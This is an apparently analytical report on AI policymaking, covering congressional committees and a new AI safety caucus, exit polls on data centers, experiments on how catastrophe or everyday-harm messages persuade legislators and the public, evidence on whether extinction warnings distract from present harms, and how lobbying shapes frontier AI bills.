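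The committee leaders' resistance is partly about power, but they can also reasonably argue that their committees already have experienced staff and the authority to write laws. When Speaker Nancy Pelosi created a select committee on global warming in 2007, the chairman of the Energy and Commerce Committee objected, and the new panel ended up able to hold hearings but not write legislation. The climate bill that the House passed in 2009 came from Energy and Commerce, and it then died in the Senate. An AI panel with the same limits could publicize incidents and question executives, but supporters of a bill would still have to win over the regular committees.

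A caucus is easier to create because nobody has to give up jurisdiction. On November 19 a group of representatives launched the House AI Safety and Innovation Caucus. Representative George Whitesides' *Reps. Whitesides, Moran, and Beyer Launch First Congressional Caucus Focused on AI* (2026) says the caucus will endorse and develop bills, have developers and outside experts brief members after serious incidents, and give members who don't sit on the relevant committees a way to contribute. The caucus can't issue subpoenas or send a bill to the floor, and it has no budget of its own.

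The AI safety caucus includes members with a wide range of opinions. Obernolte and Trahan joined, as did Greg Casar, who wants to ban superintelligence. They may agree more easily on the usefulness of a briefing than on a bill. In *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns*, Smalley (2026) counted seven Republicans among the 26 founding members. Including co-chair Nathaniel Moran of Texas, eight of the 29 members are Republicans, three of them from Utah.

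Briefings matter because congressional staff do much of the work of choosing among proposals. One aide may cover technology along with several unrelated subjects, and Congress closed its Office of Technology Assessment in 1995. An aide who receives a short summary, draft text and the name of an independent expert can start work on the proposal that afternoon. Campaigners, academics and companies try to supply this material, and companies can afford to supply much more.

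### What the exit polls measured

The midterm elections gave supporters of regulation new committee chairs, but what voters wanted is less clear. In the NBC exit poll, 23 percent called the issue crucial to their vote for Congress and another 33 percent called it a major factor, but accounts differ on what the issue was. Lau and colleagues describe the question as covering AI and data centers, while Nazzaro and Frazin, in *Voters fiercely reject data centers*, describe the answers as being about data centers. In the same poll, 76 percent said they would oppose a new data center in their community.

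CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports a similar result from a separate exit poll. More than half of voters called AI data centers a major factor, but about nine in ten said the same of government corruption, and about as many of the cost of living. When voters had to choose a single most important issue, they ranked the economy first and the state of democracy second.

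People who oppose data centers mostly give local reasons. TPM's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* describes an August survey of 1,000 adults in which 65 percent opposed having one built in their community. Asked to explain, 28 percent of respondents mentioned the environment, 15 percent their quality of life and 10 percent their utility bills. Another 13 percent expressed a broad distrust of AI or the industry. Voters also approved 40 of 41 ballot measures restricting data centers or related construction.

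An organizer of the advocacy groups' letter claimed that voters had rejected "letting billionaire AI CEOs write their own rules." Some surely had, but the ballot measures are much clearer evidence that people don't want noisy data centers that use a lot of water and power near their homes. A new member who campaigned on that issue could keep their promise by voting for a law on electricity prices, without supporting audits of frontier models. Elections can still help a proposal that few voters have heard of, because legislators who believe the public is angry about AI have a reason to look for an AI bill, and the FRONTIER Act is already written.

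### An experiment on state legislators

*Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-setting* (Schiff and Schiff, 2023) reports an experiment on what makes legislators pay attention. In late 2021, the researchers worked with an AI think tank to email more than 7,300 state legislative offices, nearly every one in the country. They randomly assigned each office one of six messages, so about 1,200 offices received each. Some messages told a story, some gave expert information, and the control messages only described the think tank. Each type came in two versions, one presenting AI as a matter of economic and international competition and the other as a matter of ethics.

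One of the ethical stories concerned Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested after a facial-recognition error. The emails linked to further material and invited legislators to a webinar. Schiff and Schiff explain in an account for general readers that they counted an office as engaged if someone clicked on the material, clicked to register for the webinar or attended it.

Expert information raised engagement by 28 percent over the control messages, and stories by 34 percent. These increases are relative, so if 100 of every 1,000 offices had responded to the control emails, about 128 would have responded to expert information and 134 to a story. Schiff and Schiff treat the two approaches as equally effective. The ethical and economic frames also did equally well, regardless of the legislator's party. Offices in better-resourced legislatures engaged more, as did those in states with less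 experience of AI policy.

Random assignment makes this good evidence that the messages caused the difference. But an aide can open a link out of curiosity, and a legislator can attend a webinar and then oppose every bill it discussed, so the result doesn't show that the messages won support for legislation. The experiment also took place about a year before OpenAI released ChatGPT, when an email about AI was more of a novelty. Offices that now get dozens may respond differently. Neither frame concerned catastrophe, so the result also doesn't show how legislators would react to a warning about extinction.

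The evidence supports the modest claim that someone promoting a bill on biased hiring software doesn't have to present it as an economic measure to get a legislator's office to read about it. A true story about one applicant may work as well as a fact sheet, so a sensible advocate would send both.

### Whether Congress follows the public

Advocates can also try to reach legislators indirectly, by getting the public to care first. Schiff (2024), in *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers*, looked for signs of this in about 4.9 million public Twitter messages about AI from 2017 to 2019 and 1,477 from members of Congress. He used time-series models to test whether a rise in one group's messages helps predict a later rise in another's.

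Public attention to AI in general and to its economic side predicted later attention in Congress, but public attention to its ethical side did not. This was contrary to the hope that ordinary people would have special influence over how Congress saw AI's social risks.

One possible reason is that members of Congress were already raising ethics much more often than the public was. In Schiff's counts, about 28 percent of congressional messages used an ethical frame, compared with 5 percent of public ones. Members may have taken the subject from researchers, civil-rights groups or the news rather than from the public.

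Schiff warns that these patterns don't prove cause and effect. A news story could prompt public messages on Monday and congressional ones on Thursday without either group influencing the other. People who post about AI are also not representative of the public, especially in years when most Americans rarely thought about it. The data end in 2019, before ChatGPT and the rise of AI safety as a separate frame.

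### Jobs, children and extinction

More recently, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested messages about catastrophe and everyday harms on 1,063 people. Messages about jobs and children had the greatest potential to get people to act. Existential risk, the danger that AI could destroy humanity, came last in every demographic group.

Trippenbach and colleagues offer three psychological explanations. People avoid thinking about their own deaths. They underestimate how fast something grows when it keeps doubling, so warnings about rapid progress sound far-fetched. They also engage more with dangers they can connect to their own lives, and a parent can picture a child confiding in a chatbot more easily than a machine taking over the world. As evidence, the researchers point out that Google searches for AI regulation stayed near zero through years of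 extinction warnings, then rose in August 2025, when newspapers reported on suicides linked to chatbots.

The 1983 nuclear war television film *The Day After* is a difficult case for this theory because it frightened millions of people with a catastrophe that hadn't happened. Trippenbach and colleagues reply that viewers knew about Hiroshima and that many remembered the bombed cities of the Second World War. If they are right, real incidents could make an AI catastrophe easier to imagine too. They ran their test before the cyberattacks of 2026, so the result may already be somewhat out of date.

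Extinction also came last in a larger British trial, which Social Change Lab published in March 2026. The group randomly assigned 3,467 adults to read about different harms from AI and measured their willingness to act. On its index, environmental harms scored 100, job losses 58 and extinction 14. The two studies had different results for how well jobs work as a message, so a campaigner shouldn't assume that a message about any one present harm will work everywhere. The high score for the environment fits the American votes on data centers.

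ControlAI, a campaign group that wants binding rules on the most powerful AI, has had success with the extinction argument that performed so badly in these tests. With a team of about three people, it persuaded more than 100 British parliamentarians from several parties to support such rules publicly. In Canada, one ControlAI employee organized a cross-party group of legislators who signed a statement, and parliamentary hearings on superintelligence followed.

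These results are compatible because a mass movement needs large numbers of busy people to march, write letters or change their votes, while ControlAI needed only a small share of British parliamentarians to sign a statement. The two houses of Parliament have roughly 1,450 members, so 100 supporters would be about 7 percent of them. A message that strongly moved 7 percent of the public and had no effect on the rest would look like a failure in an opinion test, but the same result in Parliament would give the campaign about a hundred names that could persuade other members to sign.

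The settings also differ. A legislator in a private meeting can ask questions and hear which scientists share the concern, and considering unlikely disasters is part of a legislator's job. Someone reading a short survey message can't ask questions or hear which scientists agree, and may see no way to help. The burst of activity in Congress in September 2026 is further evidence that politicians will respond to a warning about extinction, at least when it comes from an insider after a real incident.

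ControlAI's record doesn't show that extinction is the *best* message for legislators, since nobody sent a similar team to comparable members with an argument about jobs. The parliamentarians who signed may also have been those most inclined to agree. Their support has not produced a law, and the British government's promised AI bill has stalled.

Everyone involved has something at stake. Trippenbach and Scala work for the Seismic Foundation, which tries to raise public concern about AI, and one of their coauthors works for the communications agency Blue State. Their paper recommends the kind of campaign that such organizations run. But they believe that catastrophic risks are real, so they had no obvious wish to find that the extinction message fails. ControlAI has an interest in showing that its approach works, and it counts its own supporters.

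Trippenbach and colleagues hope that concern about jobs and children will create demand for broader AI rules, including rules that reduce catastrophic risk. This is the least certain part of their strategy, because a parents' group that campaigns against companion chatbots may be satisfied with a law on those alone. Campaigners who want audits of frontier AI would have to persuade those parents that the same companies need wider supervision, and be open with them about what their bill does.

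### How AI bills become partisan

A message that gets a bill onto the agenda can also lose it votes. *How New Issues Become Polarized* (Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, 2026) examines why many early state AI bills had bipartisan support and why that support later shrank. It draws on a survey of 129 state legislators and a study of four debates over laws that Idaho, Colorado and Illinois enacted between 2019 and 2022.

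Jacobson and colleagues identify four things that can set the parties against each other: how sponsors define the problem, what kind of rule they propose, who campaigns for it, and which existing policy area the bill becomes part of. Sponsors can choose the policy area, which the researchers call "subsystem shopping." For instance, a bill about software that predicts crime could enter the old argument over policing and race, but its sponsor might get further by presenting it as a question of whether the government is buying accurate products.

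Neither party had a settled position on early AI bills, and legislators often deferred to academics whom both sides trusted. Agreement became harder as AI became tied to issues that already divided the parties, as lobbying became more organized, and as legislators moved from mild measures, such as studying the technology, to stricter rules.

Only about 2 percent of the legislators whom Jacobson and colleagues contacted took the survey, though the sample broadly resembled the whole group, with slightly more Republicans. The case studies cover only bills that passed, so they are less informative about bills that died because the parties had already divided. They also concern particular uses of AI, not frontier models. But the explanation fits recent events reasonably well. In the August survey, 76 percent of Democrats and 52 percent of Republicans opposed a local data center. Majorities in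 both parties held this view until candidates used the issue to attack Republicans. A frontier AI bill tied to that fight could lose votes it might have won as a security measure.

Presenting a bill differently won't remove every disagreement. Republicans who dislike new federal agencies will recognize one in a bill, whatever the sponsors call it. Obernolte still hasn't accepted Trahan's stronger version of the FRONTIER Act. Even if every Democrat in the new Congress voted for that version, it would need four Republican senators to reach the usual 60 votes. Overriding a veto would take at least 11 Republicans in the Senate and about 31 in the House, where eight have joined the new caucus.

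## Testing whether catastrophic-risk framing diverts attention

Since at least 2023, critics of catastrophic warnings about AI have said that these warnings divert policymakers' attention from other problems. For example, if a campaigner persuades a committee to hold a hearing on runaway AI, the committee may have less time for a bill on biased hiring software. This claim, called the distraction hypothesis, is about cause and effect, so evidence can count for or against it. In 2023, most people on each side of the debate offered little evidence.

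### The claim and its steps

Joy Buolamwini, a computer scientist who founded the Algorithmic Justice League to campaign against biased AI, argued in 2023 that ranking hypothetical dangers above existing harms diverts money and legislative attention from people AI is already hurting. A *Nature* editorial on the same theme that June concluded that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive" (quoted in Price, 2024, *Big bang, low bar*). The editors also thought that doomsday talk encouraged investment in AI and weakened the case for regulating it.

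Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, worried on the day Britain's AI Safety Summit opened in November 2023 that speculative predictions could leave "proximate challenges" such as election interference "crowded out," according to Forrest (2023) in *AI could be used to interfere with 2024 elections, Nick Clegg warns*. In Concordia's *A Conversation with Sir Nick Clegg, President of Global Affairs of Meta*, he said that people who spend all their time anticipating tomorrow won't fix today's problems. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports that a committee of Britain's House of Lords later gave policymakers a similar warning, though the committee didn't rule out catastrophe.

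These critics wanted different things. Buolamwini wanted stricter rules for the systems already in use. Clegg preferred regulating uses of AI to regulating the technology itself. He also warned against premature calls for regulation, according to *Meta exec and former U.K. Deputy Prime Minister compares AI fears* (Hogg, 2023). *Nature*'s editors thought catastrophic warnings helped companies avoid regulation, yet Clegg, an executive at one of the largest companies, was playing those warnings down. Neither side's motives show whether the warnings divert attention.

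The hypothesis has four steps:

1. Policymakers' attention is limited.
2. Warnings of catastrophe take some of it.
3. Present harms therefore get less attention than they would have had.
4. Policy on present harms ends up weaker.

The argument can fail at the third step if legislators spend time on AI catastrophe that they would otherwise have spent on farm or tax policy. It can also fail at the fourth step, because some bills pass more easily when few people are watching.

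### Limited attention and limited worry

The usual source for the first step is Hilgartner and Bosk's 1988 model of how social problems rise and fall. They treated public attention as scarce and argued that newspapers, legislatures and other places of public debate each have a limited "carrying capacity." Problems compete for space and need fresh drama to keep it. Success in one place also helps a problem spread to others. A story about AI escaping human control is dramatic, so under this model it should compete well against a story about credit scoring.

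Zhu (1992), in *Issue Competition and Attention Distraction*, turned the idea into a zero-sum theory, in which one issue can gain attention only if another loses it. An American network newscast then had about 22 minutes for 12 to 15 stories, and survey respondents typically named no more than four or five important issues even when there was no limit. Zhu tested the theory by comparing weekly news coverage of the federal budget deficit, the Persian Gulf conflict and the recession with polls about the country's most important problem between June 1990 and April 1991. Some of the issues drew attention from each other, while in other pairs only one issue drew attention from the other.

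Data from a much longer period suggest the same thing. In *Competition, Cooperation, and Coexistence*, Peng and Zhu (2022) studied the issues that concerned Americans from 1958 to 2020 and found that competition among issues was more common than cooperation or peaceful coexistence, according to CCR's *Peng and Zhu (2022) Unleashed an Agenda-setting Theory 3.0* (2022), published by the research center that Zhu directs.

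This is good evidence for the first step but much weaker evidence for the third. A war and a budget deficit are separate subjects, but voters and editors may treat AI catastrophe and AI discrimination as parts of the same one. If so, a frightening story about one could increase interest in the other, and the attention would come from subjects unrelated to AI.

The psychologist Elke Weber and others suggested that people have a "finite pool of worry," so worrying more about one danger makes them worry less about another. Sisco and colleagues (2023) used the start of the COVID-19 pandemic to test this against a separate idea, that people have a finite pool of attention. Attention to climate change fell as the virus took over public discussion, but people who worried more about the virus didn't worry less about the climate, and if anything the two worries rose together.

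The same may be true of attention to AI risks. People could keep worrying about deepfakes and discrimination but spend less time discussing them, and a survey that measured only worry would not detect the change.

### Share and amount

Even a fall in attention to present harms can be hard to identify. Suppose the public and its representatives devote 100 units of attention to AI, such as news stories or hours of debate, and the total rises to 180 after a series of warnings of catastrophe.

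| Invented example | Before the warnings | After the warnings |
|---|---|---|
| Total attention to AI | 100 units | 180 units |
| Share for present harms | 95% | 70% |
| Amount for present harms | 95 units | 126 units |
| Amount for catastrophe | 5 units | 54 units |

Someone who looked only at the share would conclude that catastrophe had pushed present harms aside. But present harms gained 31 units.

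That gain doesn't refute the distraction hypothesis either, because interest in AI might have grown without the warnings. If the popularity of chatbots alone would have raised the total to 150 units, and present harms had kept their old share of 95 percent, they would have received 142.5 units. The warnings would then have reduced attention to present harms by 16.5 units, even though that attention rose over the period. The break-even total is about 133 units. If the total would have been lower than that without the warnings, then the warnings increased attention to present harms.

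The calculation is different when the total can't grow. If a committee can hold only 20 AI hearings a year, the same change in share cuts its hearings on present harms from 19 to 14. The distraction hypothesis is therefore more plausible for committee hearings than for online articles, whose total number can grow.

### Three experiments on the public

The best test so far measured ordinary people's concerns. For *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) ran three online experiments with 10,800 participants in total, none of whom took part in more than one. They recruited 3,000 Americans for the first in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons for the second in May, and 4,800 Americans for the third in June.

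Participants in three treatment groups each read five news headlines with short introductions, about either existential risks, immediate harms or AI's benefits. A control group read none. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*, so that differences in style wouldn't affect the answers. Participants then rated what AI was capable of causing, how likely various outcomes were within ten years, and how large their impact would be.

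The table shows how existential-risk headlines changed those ratings. A dash means that the article reports no such result for that study.

| Rating | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI can cause existential risks (1–5) | +0.28 | — | +0.25 |
| AI can cause immediate harms (1–5) | +0.18 | — | +0.12, unclear |
| Immediate harms are likely (1–10) | — | +0.36, unclear | +0.07, unclear |
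| Immediate harms would have a large impact (1–10) | — | −0.42, borderline | +0.11, unclear |

The headlines made people take existential risk a little more seriously, which shows that participants had absorbed them. Concern about immediate harms mostly stayed the same or rose. Participants in every group also thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so.

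The fall of 0.42 points in the second study suggests distraction, but it may be due to chance. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance across the three studies, and testing that many will produce some striking results by luck. After they corrected for this, the fall had a p-value of 0.051, just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. The third, larger study didn't reproduce it, and a rough calculation from the published figures suggests that study makes a fall of more than about 0.2 points unlikely. So if reading a few such headlines distracts people, the effect is probably small.

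The ratings also did not force participants to choose between harms. Someone could give both bias and extinction nine out of ten, but a legislator with one hearing slot has to pick one. The researchers did ask participants in the first two studies to rank the harms, which forces a choice, but their article focuses on the ratings. Reading five headlines in one sitting also cannot reproduce the effect of years of news coverage.

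*Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* treats the result as proof that the distraction claim "simply is not true." Hoes was more careful, saying in a University of Zurich announcement that discussion of long-term risks doesn't "automatically" come at the expense of attention to present problems. The sounder reading is in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), which also takes the experiments as evidence against distraction in individuals, but leaves open whether catastrophic warnings affect funding, expertise and regulators' priorities.

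### Grunewald's indicators

In late 2023, several months after a surge of warnings about AI catastrophe, Erich Grunewald looked for real-world signs that the warnings were distracting from other issues. He examined policies, Google searches, Twitter followers, grants and the history of environmentalism.

President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI covered bias, fraud, privacy and job losses as well as catastrophic risks. Well-known critics of present-day AI gained Twitter followers at least as quickly as before. In 2021, the Ford Foundation granted the Algorithmic Justice League $570,000 over five years. In August 2023, it granted the group $1.33 million over three years, nearly four times as much per year. Ten American foundations then announced more than $200 million for work on AI's present effects.

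Grunewald also estimated how searches about existential risk affected other searches, controlling for general interest in AI. Most of the effects were too small to distinguish from zero. Searches about copyright seemed to fall by 0.3 standard deviations for each standard deviation increase in interest in existential risk, while searches for the Algorithmic Justice League rose by the same amount. He acknowledged that the model probably omitted factors that could affect both kinds of search.

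The clearest evidence that catastrophic-risk framing does divert attention came from the British summit. Three of its four roundtables on risks concerned catastrophe or loss of control, and only one concerned democracy, rights and fairness. The organizers said that international meetings suited global dangers, and that national governments and existing international bodies could handle the rest. That explanation is reasonable, but the number of roundtables was limited, so giving three to catastrophe left less time to discuss discrimination.

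Grunewald regarded each indicator as weak, and disclosed that he worked in AI governance and was closer to the people worried about existential risk. The timing is a bigger problem than his sympathies, because foundations may take months to change priorities and legislatures often take years. President Trump also revoked the executive order in January 2025, which shows how briefly a policy can last.

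### The philosophers' version

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) reconstructs the critics' reasoning as a formal argument. In this reconstruction, critics claim that existential warnings increase investment in AI, let technology executives dominate policy debates, help companies direct discussion toward the future, and lead politicians to write laws about future systems. They conclude that if all this happens, society neglects AI's present harms.

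Swoboda and colleagues tested the argument that warnings of catastrophe divert attention by asking whether each alleged effect exists, whether the warnings cause it, and whether it would distract anyone. Investment in generative AI rose nearly eightfold in 2023, to $25.2 billion, but they thought ChatGPT's success was a simpler explanation than fear of extinction. Executives have long dominated debates about their industries, usually by minimizing dangers. In 2024, Governor Newsom signed bills on deepfakes while vetoing SB 1047, the bill about catastrophic risk. They concluded that the argument was largely unsupported, though they accepted that there are some trade-offs. For instance, removing bias from training data may do little about a model that escapes human control.

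Their paper handles the claims about hype and corporate strategy well. It covers the simplest kind of distraction less thoroughly, which is that a legislature runs out of time for other work. Newsom's veto shows that a governor could resist a catastrophe bill, but legislators had already spent months on it. The paper also relies on Grunewald for much of its evidence about attention, so the two sources aren't fully independent. One of the philosophers, Risto Uuk, works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extreme risks.

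Some researchers see AI's current harms and its catastrophic risks as connected. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that the social and political damage AI already does could make other existential risks worse. Brauner and Chan argue in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks* that dealing with current problems could help prevent extinction. If they are right, time spent on disinformation could also help reduce catastrophic risk. Incident reporting could help with both kinds of harm if a law defined incidents broadly enough.

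Even if catastrophic-risk framing does divert attention, the diversion might be worthwhile. Price's rule is that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before people should take it seriously. Commercial aviation has roughly one serious accident for every 10 million flights, and Price suggests that the acceptable risk from an AI that threatened the whole species should be no higher than that. He wants work on both short-term and long-term risks. His rule gives legislators a reason to listen to a warning, but they can't use it to decide how many hearings to hold. If a committee can do little about catastrophe this year but could finish a good law on hiring software, it may do more good by finishing that law.

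### From citizens to legislatures

Zhu distinguished what each policymaker cares about from what the institution does. Because a committee has limited time, it could drop its discrimination bill to make room for another even if every member cared about discrimination as much as ever. The experiments on citizens can't detect this because their participants didn't have to allocate limited time as a group.

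Politicians do not act on everything they notice. In *What draws political elites' attention and why*, Sevenans, Walgrave and Epping surveyed Belgian members of parliament about the previous week's news. They argue that politicians remember a story if it is easy to take in and are more likely to discuss it if it is useful to their party, but intend to act on it only if it also fits something they can do in their institution. Members of a parliament could therefore spend a week discussing a warning about extinction without setting aside any other bill.

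Public opinion is also an unreliable guide to what Congress will take up. Schiff's study of Twitter messages found that public attention to the ethics of AI didn't predict later attention in Congress. Tests of how well messages sway the public, such as the one by Trippenbach and colleagues, don't help much either, since a message that fails to sway voters can still take up a committee's time.

Between September and December 2023, Senate leader Chuck Schumer hosted nine private forums on AI for senators. Only the eighth was mainly about doomsday risks. Others dealt with jobs, elections, privacy, copyright and high-impact uses such as health care. It is hard to argue that catastrophic risk dominated the Senate's agenda at the time, even though leading AI scientists and executives had signed a statement about extinction a few months earlier. But the forums were only discussions, and Congress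 passed little AI legislation on any subject afterward.

### The European delay

The sequence of events that most suggests distraction comes from the European Union. The AI Act, as the European Commission proposed it in 2021, centered on duties for high-risk uses of AI, such as hiring, credit and policing. Negotiators later added the rules for general-purpose models. The main high-risk duties were due to start on August 2, 2026, the same day the Commission gained the power to fine developers of general-purpose models.

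The Commission got its power on time, but the high-risk duties didn't start. A law called the Digital Omnibus took effect on July 27, six days before the deadline. According to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), it postponed the duties to December 2, 2027, for one group of systems and August 2, 2028, for another. A rejected job applicant will therefore wait at least 16 months longer for some of the Act's most important protections.

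The Commission's explanation was that the technical standards companies needed weren't ready. European standards bodies write those standards, while the Commission's AI Office oversaw the voluntary code for general-purpose models. Work on the code therefore didn't directly take staff from the standards. But the Commission also missed a February 2026 deadline for its own guidelines on which uses count as high-risk. If officials who could have written the guidelines were working on frontier models instead, that would be evidence of diversion. Staffing records could show whether they were.

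In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies also called for a two-year pause on both the high-risk rules and the rules for general-purpose models. Policymakers delayed only the high-risk rules. That doesn't show they cared more about catastrophe, because the rules for general-purpose models apply to far fewer companies, and the code explaining them was finished in July 2025. Those rules also aren't only about catastrophe, since they cover copyright and, for the most powerful models, risks to fundamental rights.

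The Omnibus also banned AI-generated intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material, effective December 2, 2026. Because the law added these protections against present harms while delaying others, a general lack of attention to present harms can't fully explain the delay.

### Colorado's discrimination law

In 2024 Colorado passed the first broad American law against discrimination by AI systems that make important decisions. It would have required developers and the businesses using these systems to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination, and the businesses to assess the systems' effects. Legislators postponed it from February to June 2026, then replaced it before it took effect. The new law drops the general duty of care and relies more on telling people about automated decisions, explaining those decisions and letting people ask for human review.

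California, New York and Illinois enacted frontier AI laws over roughly the same period. From these dates alone, one might conclude that American legislators had given up protecting people from discrimination in order to protect them from catastrophe.

The dates don't reliably show the cause. Governor Jared Polis and President Trump had both paid attention to Colorado's discrimination law and disliked it. Polis asked legislators to improve the act on the day he signed it in May 2024, more than a year before any state had a frontier law. He objected to the burden on businesses and the difficulty of having different rules in each state. Trump's December 2025 order on state AI laws criticized the act by name, on the ground that it could force models to give false answers.

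A hearing in Sacramento also can't use up committee time in Denver. Catastrophic warnings could have weakened the Colorado act indirectly, by drawing away national advocacy groups, donors or journalists who would have defended it. Evidence for this would have to come from the groups themselves, such as a budget showing that money moved from civil rights to frontier safety.

### What legislatures passed

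The record so far shows no pattern of legislatures that passed frontier laws doing less about present harms. Such a pattern should appear if attention to catastrophe displaced attention to those harms.

| Legislature | Law on frontier or general-purpose models | Action on present harms |
|---|---|---|
| California | SB 53, September 2025 | Companion chatbot law, October 2025 |
| New York | RAISE Act, signed December 2025 and amended March 2026 | Law on chatbots and children, 2026 |
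| Illinois | SB 315, 2026 | Law on discrimination in hiring, 2024; limits on AI therapy, 2025 |
| Colorado | None | Discrimination law, 2024, replaced by a milder one in 2026 |
| US Congress | None | Take It Down Act, 2025 |
| European Union | Duties from August 2025; fines from August 2026 | High-risk duties postponed; ban on AI-generated intimate imagery |

All three states with frontier laws also acted on present harms, while the state that weakened its discrimination law has no frontier law. Congress passed the Take It Down Act, which makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones, and requires platforms to remove them. No federal bill on catastrophic AI risk has become law.

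These six cases can't prove that attention to catastrophe helps. California may have passed both kinds of AI law because it passes many technology laws, partly thanks to its full-time, well-staffed legislature. It also rejected some stronger protections. In October 2025, within weeks of signing SB 53, Newsom vetoed one bill that would have restricted companion chatbots for children more tightly and another on automated decisions at work. He objected that both were too broad. He didn't cite catastrophe as a reason, but nobody can say whether legislators with more time would have written narrower bills.

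Counts of laws show a similar pattern. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025* counted 49 state AI laws passed in 2023 and 131 in 2024, the year after the surge of extinction warnings. For 2025, the National Conference of State Legislatures counted about 100 measures in 38 states, while Trevor Wagener counted 131. The totals vary because researchers define AI laws differently.

Far more states have laws on deepfakes than on frontier AI. Ballotpedia, which tracks state legislation, found that 47 states had a deepfake law by the middle of 2025. About 28 states had laws on deepfakes in elections. By December 2026, only three states had frontier laws. Only California's and New York's were signed in 2024 or 2025, and they make up less than 1% of the state AI laws passed in those years, whichever total one uses for 2025.

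Counting laws can mislead because it gives every law equal weight. A short bill adding AI-generated images to an existing crime may pass after one hearing, while California argued over SB 1047 and SB 53 for two years. Two bills like those could take more of policymakers' attention than twenty short ones. The counts do rule out the strongest version of the distraction hypothesis, in which legislatures fixated on catastrophe stop making laws about anything else.

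### Industry pressure as another explanation

The distraction hypothesis also doesn't easily explain why laws on deepfakes did so well and laws on discrimination did so badly. Both kinds of law address present harms, so both should have suffered if concern about catastrophic risk had simply drawn attention away from those harms.

The cost to business explains the difference better. A law against sexual deepfakes mainly punishes the people who make them, and a chatbot law affects a limited number of companies. A broad discrimination law applies to banks, insurers, hospitals, landlords and employers, as well as the companies that sell them software. The EU's high-risk rules have a similar reach. Frontier laws impose most of their duties on a handful of developers, at least one of which, Anthropic, supported SB 53. Virginia had no frontier law, but its governor still vetoed a bill much like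 Colorado's in March 2025, saying it would burden businesses and slow the growth of AI.

Attention and pressure can be hard to separate, because lobbying may determine which issues legislators consider. Cotton (2015), in *Competing for Attention*, models a policymaker who lacks time to study every proposal and reads those from the groups that contribute the most. In the model, this generally leads to the best policy. That result seems too hopeful for AI discrimination, since people often don't know that software has rejected them and can hardly outbid the companies that sell it.

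A company could also talk about catastrophe in public while lobbying against discrimination rules in private. Evidence of that would support part of the critics' case, even if legislators weren't distracted. A frontier bill with a broad preemption clause would displace protections more directly, by canceling them regardless of how much attention legislators had given them.

### A study that would decide

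A convincing test would measure how legislatures spend their time. Researchers could record every AI bill and hearing in the 50 states over several years, sort them by subject, and check what happened to bills on present harms after the same committee took up a bill on frontier AI. They would need to compare these committees with similar ones that did not take up a frontier bill.

Researchers could test for diversion by comparing committees that took up a frontier bill with similar committees that did not. Suppose hearings on present harms, such as discrimination, rose from 10 to 12 in committees with a frontier bill. If they rose from 10 to 15 in the other committees, the frontier bill probably displaced three hearings. If they rose only to 11, it may have added one. Committees choose which bills to take up, so the researchers would have to account for party control, staff numbers and lobbying.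 The comparison would work best around a sudden event outside the legislature's control, such as the disclosure of the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, although most state legislatures had already finished their sessions by then.

An experiment could test the earlier steps more cleanly. Researchers could email the same 7,300 or so state legislative offices that Schiff and Schiff did, sending half a briefing on catastrophic risk and half a briefing on an unrelated topic. A week later, they could invite all the offices to an event about discrimination. If 5 percent would normally sign up, the experiment would have a good chance of detecting a fall to about 3.5 percent, but could easily miss a smaller one. The result would show whether a warning about catastrophe makes an office less willing to spend time on a present harm, though only the study of hearings and bills could show whether the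 public ends up with weaker laws.

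## Tracing how lobbying changes a bill

Companies and campaign groups ask for many of the changes that legislators make to frontier AI bills. Spending reports show who lobbied and successive drafts show what changed, but together they don't establish that the lobbying caused the change. The best evidence is a written request, followed by a matching amendment that the bill's author admits making in response. That evidence exists for parts of SB 1047, California's vetoed bill, but there is much less of it for New York's RAISE Act.

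### Help for legislators who already agree

*Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy* (2006), by Richard Hall and Alan Deardorff, argues that lobbyists mostly give free help to legislators who already share their goals, rather than buying votes or winning over opponents. The help consists of research, political intelligence and labor, such as drafting a bill or counting likely votes. This would explain why lobbyists spend so much time with their allies.

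In an invented example, a senator's office has 30 staff hours this month for two bills she supports, one on privacy and one on AI audits. Each takes 20 hours to draft, so the office can finish only one. If a campaign group does 15 hours of the work on the audit bill, the office can finish both, without anyone having changed the senator's mind. Outside help on catastrophic risk can therefore leave an office with more time for present harms, such as privacy violations. The two bills would still compete for a hearing, because a campaign group can't supply more committee time.

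A lobbyist first needs a meeting, and campaign donors get more of them. Joshua Kalla and David Broockman tested this in *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials* (2016). An advocacy group asked 191 congressional offices to meet some of its local members, all of whom had donated to political campaigns, but it mentioned the donations in only some randomly chosen requests. When the group described the members as donors, 12.5 percent of offices offered a meeting with the member of Congress or the chief of staff, compared with 2.4 percent when it described them as constituents.

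This is strong evidence that being a donor helps people get meetings. The percentages are based on only a handful of meetings, so the size of the advantage is uncertain. The experiment also didn't test whether anyone voted differently afterward. Companies can also hire someone who already has access. After Donald Trump's re-election, OpenAI hired Miller Strategies, whose head had served as a finance chair for Trump's inauguration, according to ABC News' *Trump-aligned lobbyists flourish as companies flock to try to gain administration's favor*.

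For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Kevin Wei and three colleagues interviewed 17 experts on AI policy about regulatory capture. The experts named these channels of industry influence most often:

| Channel | Interviews that mentioned it, out of 17 |
|---|---|
| Agenda-setting, or steering which problems officials discuss | 15 |
| Advocacy, including ordinary lobbying | 13 |
| Influence over academic research | 10 |
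| Control of the information officials receive | 9 |
| Officials' deference to high-status companies and people | 7 |
| Influence over the media | 7 |

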